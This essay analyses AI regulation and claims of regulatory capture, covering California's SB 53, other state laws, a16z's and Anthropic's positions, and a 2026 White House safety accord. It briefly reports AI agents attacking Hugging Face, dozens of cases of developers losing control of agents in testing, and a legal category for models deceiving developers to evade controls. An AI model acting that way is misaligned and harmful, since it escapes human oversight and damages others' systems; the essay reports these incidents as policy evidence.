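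The compute threshold could also cover more companies even if the legislature never changes it, because a training run of 10^26 operations gets cheaper as chips improve. Those companies would at first have only the lighter duties in the table's middle column. The heavier duties would apply only if they also had $500 million in revenue, unless the legislature changed the revenue threshold.

Some startups will grow past both thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that this creates a "regulatory cliff", with companies limiting their computing power or arranging their business to stay below the revenue threshold. A cliff matters most when the cost of crossing the thresholds is large relative to the company. In the worked example, that cost was 0.1 percent of revenue, which would hardly be worth restructuring a business to avoid, though a founder might also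 fear the publicity and legal risk of being covered.

Perault argues that legislation for "three to five companies" assumes that the market is closed and that no startup will join the leaders. SB 53's wording does not close the market, since it names no companies and places fairly light duties on a newcomer that reaches the frontier with little revenue. But Brookings says that much of the law codifies what the leading companies already claim to do. Those companies may therefore pay little extra to comply, while a challenger has to build the same procedures from scratch. This seems the best version of the entrenchment argument, though it applies to a challenger already taking in half a billion dollars a year, not to the companies McCune usually describes.

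Exempt companies might still bear compliance costs because of demands from customers and investors. If a large customer starts asking every AI supplier for a risk assessment, a startup may have to write one even if the law doesn't require it. Brookings reports that some venture capitalists fear such indirect costs, while others now see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Investors have some control over these costs, since they help decide what a startup must produce to raise money.

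### SB 53 in its first year

Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article says that no existing model reached the compute threshold, which contradicts the statement in the *SB 53 FAQs* that OpenAI and xAI had publicly known models above it. Its company count is more plausible, and fits Woodside's account of the law much better than McCune's.

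The main public accusation of the first year is against OpenAI, one of those companies. In May 2026 OpenAI published the safety plan that SB 53 requires and promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, says OpenAI then released three models without assigning the tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It did assess the models under a separate internal framework, but the Midas Project objects that this framework has no category for loss of control.

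No startup is involved in that dispute, as one would expect with a law whose thresholds are so high. But a single year is too short to show whether companies have turned down investment or slowed their growth to avoid being covered. The largest gap in the evidence is still compliance costs. Data on what a few companies actually spent to comply with SB 53 would test McCune's argument better than examples of garage startups.

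Evidence from the law's first year better supports another objection, that disclosure may not make anyone safer. Reason Foundation worries that companies will file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and that the reports will become a formality. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called the law "a step forward" but wanted stronger outside evaluations and thought its penalties were fairly weak. OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for three violations.

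The incident rules are narrow as well. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of these losses of control may not have counted as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke this. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories in response to the bill's opponents.

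California brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which supports a16z's argument that existing law can be applied to AI companies. But the state sued after the break-in, and after what it says were months of ignored warnings.

None of this makes SB 53 a burden on startups. If the reports are too weak to be useful, legislators could repeal or strengthen the reporting requirement, and the evidence from 2026 points towards strengthening it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute, a more market-minded think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology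 changes too fast for detailed rules. a16z can't easily reject the principle, since its own federal roadmap includes a transparency standard for models.

### Fifty regimes or one federal standard

McCune's fear of a patchwork of state laws also rests on fixed costs. If a company had to comply with fifty different laws at $500,000 a year each, it would pay $25 million a year, five times the revenue of the startup in the example. Identical laws would cost much less, because the company could do most of the work once.

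a16z counted more than 1,000 state AI proposals in 2025 and argued that some would impose heavy costs on developers in other states, often for unclear benefits at home. Its preferred remedy is a federal law with preemption, which means that it would displace state laws on the same subject. Most proposals never become law, so the count says more about legislators' interest in AI than about what a startup has to obey.

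State laws on frontier models have been quite consistent. Illinois became the third state with such a law in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' definitions, duties and enforcement are nearly identical, although Illinois also makes large developers hire independent auditors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states with laws may shape national policy because developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. That would reduce duplication, but it would also give a few state legislatures a great deal of power over the rest of the country, which is a fair reason to want Congress to decide.

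The bill sponsors mostly agree that Congress should set the rules. Bores told Transformer that the best version of the RAISE Act would be a federal one, but that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes said Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict. The disagreement is over whether states should wait, and whether a federal law should replace theirs with something weaker.

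A startup below the thresholds would save almost nothing if Congress replaced all three frontier laws, because they require almost nothing of it now. It could save more from a single national rule for the uses of AI that laws such as Colorado's regulate.

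## The claim that leading AI companies write the rules

McCune's clearest argument about capture concerns who designs the tests that AI models must pass. The argument would hold even if nobody had exaggerated the dangers of AI. He made it in the spring of 2026, in a podcast episode that a16z released after 16 April.

### Ten laboratories and a regulator

Benchmarks are standard tests that score what a model can do or how safely it behaves. McCune imagines the ten biggest laboratories drawing up their own benchmarks and a federal body approving them. He says the approver could be the Commerce Department or one of two bodies inside it: NIST, which sets technical standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. A startup would then have to pass tests that its rivals designed. Without cheating, the rivals could pick tests that suit the way they already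 build models, and a regulator with less expertise might not notice.

McCune calls this a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes rules for its own members with a regulator's approval, and says such arrangements are common in finance. The best-known American example is FINRA, which writes rules for brokerage firms, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, and small firms elect as many board members as large firms do, whereas the body McCune imagines belongs entirely to the ten biggest companies. His example is a good argument against that design but a weaker one against self-regulation in general.

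He also warned that some bills and frameworks are "wolves in sheep's clothing" that their supporters use as first steps toward something larger. He didn't name one at that point, so the warning is hard to check against the wording of a bill.

In the same conversation, Perault extended the term "licensing" from mandatory test scores to voluntary certification that gives companies some protection from lawsuits. Suppose a certificate costs $500,000. A large company can easily afford one, but a startup with $5 million in revenue may not be able to, and would then face lawsuits that its competitor avoids. Perault admits that licensing is "probably not exactly the right term" for this. The startup could still sell its product, but he is right that a valuable enough reward can make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse.

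McCune's alternative, as he and Perault discussed it, is to have several affordable benchmarks. Companies would test their models, customers would compare the results, and CAISI or NIST could report on which benchmarks were good. This would make it harder for one group of companies to control the test. But it would also let a company choose the benchmark on which it scores best, and it would do little for people harmed by a model they never chose to use.

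### The case for outside certification

Supporters of certification share some of McCune's distrust of the laboratories. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would compete with each other, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies should not police themselves.

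A California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. State-approved private bodies would certify AI developers, and the original bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This is close to the scheme Perault fears. The bill's supporters could reply that startups have more to gain than large companies from knowing in advance what counts as reasonable care, since one long lawsuit could put a startup out of business. That advantage depends on the price of certification, which a legislature could subsidise for small firms.

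Competition between private regulators could also lead an AI company to choose the least demanding one, as banks before 2008 could shop around for favourable credit ratings. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government withdraw the licence of any private regulator that failed to meet its targets. The government would therefore still need the expertise to judge whether the regulators are doing their job, even though the scheme assumes it lacks that expertise.

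### What the companies asked for in 2023

McCune's argument assumes that large AI companies want rules of this kind, and in 2023 some did. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. A few days later he and his fellow OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which compared the oversight they wanted with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licensing.

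Both of OpenAI's proposals left room for smaller developers. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and the founders' article argued against licences or audits for models below a high threshold. This was a narrower request than the one a16z usually describes, though it doesn't prove good faith, since a company can support a threshold today and expect its rivals to cross it later. Not everyone in the industry agreed with OpenAI. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who sat beside Altman, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is nearly a16z's own position.

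McCune compares licensing with American nuclear policy, which he says produced two or three new plants in 50 years. That figure is too low. Dozens of reactors opened after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, though utilities had ordered most of them earlier. High construction costs and public fear also discouraged new orders. His more careful point is that an agency can stifle an industry without anyone intending it, which is a reasonable objection to licensing even if no company has captured the agency.

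The White House commitments of July 2023 are better evidence for his account. Seven companies promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release. On his 2025 podcast with McCune, Perault objected that these companies had negotiated the terms for building advanced AI without any other developers or future startups present. One of the seven, Inflection AI, was a young company, although it had already raised more than $1 billion. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that 15 companies had signed by the end of 2023, that Apple joined in July 2024, and that Biden's executive order built on the commitments.

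A small group of companies therefore helped write a voluntary text that later influenced government policy. That is influence over rules, but not yet a barrier to entry. The order's main reporting duty applied only to developers of very large models, and Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office.

McCune also says he attended a meeting at which powerful Biden officials predicted that only two or three companies would be able to compete in AI. He says the officials wanted to control those companies so tightly that they would almost become an arm of the government. His account matches the one Andreessen and Horowitz have given, but all three work for the same firm. If his account is accurate, it shows that officials were content with a closed market, but not that the companies had asked for one.

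### What the companies did about state bills

Most of the large companies resisted when legislators wrote actual bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, as did a16z. OpenAI argued in a letter that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that Congress should deal with the risks. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, and that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it would cover anyone who did business there. Elon Musk, who owned the rival laboratory xAI, supported the bill.

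Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of separate state duties, and trade associations whose members include Google and Meta lobbied against SB 53. Brockman went further by funding the same super PAC network as a16z, two years after he signed a call for international inspection of advanced AI.

Microsoft moved in the same direction. In November 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Brad Smith published a joint policy statement with Andreessen and Horowitz, which favoured rules on the misuse of AI over rules on the technology itself. Fourteen months earlier, Smith had asked the Senate to require licences for AI.

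This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incumbents were behind the state bills. Stigler's truck limits suited the railroads, so we would not expect railroads to have spent money on stopping them. The AI companies may have opposed strong bills to get weak ones that they could comply with cheaply, and SB 53 did end up close to what several of them already claimed to do. But weakening a law usually makes compliance easier for startups too, so it is an odd way to keep them out.

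OpenAI's requests in Washington would be better evidence for McCune's claim. In March 2025, it proposed relief from state rules on advanced models for AI companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government. That relief would be valuable, and a large company with a Washington office could join the scheme much more easily than a startup could. But the relief was preemption, which a16z also wants.

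### Anthropic and the charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic is the exception among the large developers, and critics have focused on it. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It also argued that without a legal requirement, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

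In October 2025 Clark published an essay describing his fear of increasingly powerful AI systems and comparing them to mysterious creatures. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. A week later Amodei replied at greater length that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

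Amodei's reply answers the accusation about startups well but leaves open whether the law helps Anthropic against other large companies. Anthropic already had a published safety policy and staff to maintain it, so a law requiring one would cost it less than a big rival that had done less. Economists would call this raising rivals' costs. Anthropic said fairly openly that it wanted to stop competitors from gaining by doing less, which could benefit the public as well as Anthropic. An advantage over other large companies would be a different kind of capture from the one Sacks described.

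"Principally responsible" is also a strong claim about state legislation. State proposals in 2025 covered subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and Anthropic had taken a public position on very few of them.

Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that Anthropic weakens the bills it is supposed to be behind. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators dropped plans for a new regulatory agency and removed the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted much of this. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Clark also criticised New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, saying that its definitions were too broad and its fines posed a real risk to smaller companies. Gounardes said this was wrong, because he had designed the bill not to apply to smaller companies.

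Anthropic's co-founder used McCune's argument against a safety bill and got the sponsors' usual answer. The two sets of critics can't both be entirely right about the company. Its conduct looks most like that of a firm that wants some regulation, on terms it can easily accept. Such conduct is worth watching and gives Anthropic influence over the text of laws, but these episodes don't show the company trying to keep startups out.

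### The charge that a16z is the one seeking capture

a16z accuses others of writing the rules, which raises the question of how much it writes them itself. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call McCune at a16z before anyone else outside government when they are considering moves on AI. A five-person startup does not have the same access as a16z, whose assets the article puts at $90 billion.

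The firm also has ties to the administration. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a White House adviser on AI, and McCune credited "Sriram, our former colleague" along with Sacks for the administration's progress on AI policy. Marc Andreessen advises Trump on science and technology.

In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access all along. He recalls them complaining in 2024 that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden. By their own account, they had already met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, which is more access than most startups could expect.

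Access alone does not establish capture. Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that a16z had pushed policy away from the public interest. The firm supported the failed moratorium on state AI laws, which McCune still thinks was right. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and the White House followed it with a framework in which it asked Congress to displace state laws that impose undue burdens. Perault was pleased that the framework focused on displacing state rules about development, as a16z had recommended.

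The government's proposal closely matched what a16z wanted. But Trump had his own political reasons to favour deregulation, and OpenAI and others also wanted preemption, so it is difficult to say how much of the policy is a16z's work. Masnick himself describes Trump in his headline as "shutting down AI" despite the investors' support, which hardly suggests that they control him.

McCune defends preemption by comparing AI with finance and energy, where federal and state rules coexist. He says states would keep an important role, and asks whether anyone would want California to set financial rules for the whole country. This is a respectable argument about federalism, but preempting the frontier safety laws is a less convincing way to help startups, because most of the savings would go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

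a16z would share in some of those savings. It has invested in OpenAI and in Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and Andreessen has long sat on Meta's board. Its interests also differ from those of an independent startup in another way. In Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan Goes to Washington*, David Karpf of George Washington University argues that many Little Tech advocates borrow the language of antitrust to get deregulation and higher profits for venture capitalists. He points to a complaint in a16z's agenda that regulators were blocking big companies from buying startups. An investor gets paid when Google buys a startup, but Google then has one competitor fewer.

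McCune says a16z wants good rules and has no fixed position for or against large companies. He says startups and the big firms are "not always a hundred percent aligned", that this isn't necessarily good or bad, and that some large companies have done useful lobbying for the whole industry. a16z has sided with large companies on some issues, as in its joint statement with Microsoft, and against them on others, as in its criticism of licensing. His answer would be more persuasive with an example of a16z supporting a rule that helped startups and cost OpenAI or xAI money.

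### The White House accord of September 2026

The nearest thing to McCune's ten laboratories now exists, and it came from the administration that a16z supports. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, together with Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

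1. Internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. In early December, they and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January.

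McCune and a16z do not appear to have commented publicly on the accord, so applying his argument to it is analysis, not a report of his views. The accord already matches part of his scenario, because six of the most powerful AI companies are setting safety standards together with the government's approval, and no startup has signed. Perault complained in 2025 that the seven companies in Biden's first commitments had left everyone else out, and the same complaint applies to this smaller group.

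The accord still creates no barrier, because it imposes no legal duty and a startup that ignores it can release a model as before. It also offers no protection from lawsuits, so it does not yet fit even Perault's broader idea of licensing.

That could change quickly. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become laws or regulations, and a government department could ask for compliance before it buys an AI product. A court might also use the standards to judge whether a developer was careful. A five-person startup has no independent directors to form a committee, so a law that copied the accord without California's exemption for smaller companies would have much of the effect McCune fears. His argument, applied consistently, would support giving startups a say in the January standards and an exemption in any law that followed.

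Sacks is similarly inconsistent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, a year after accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, he praised the accord's signatories for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic is one of the six companies now setting the standards. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Safety advocates dislike the arrangement for a different reason. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) and said it left the companies a lot of freedom. In McCune's scenario, the laboratories write tests that are too hard for their rivals. Robinson's worry is closer to the reverse, that companies policing themselves will ask too little of themselves. This is the more immediate risk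 because no law backs the accord.
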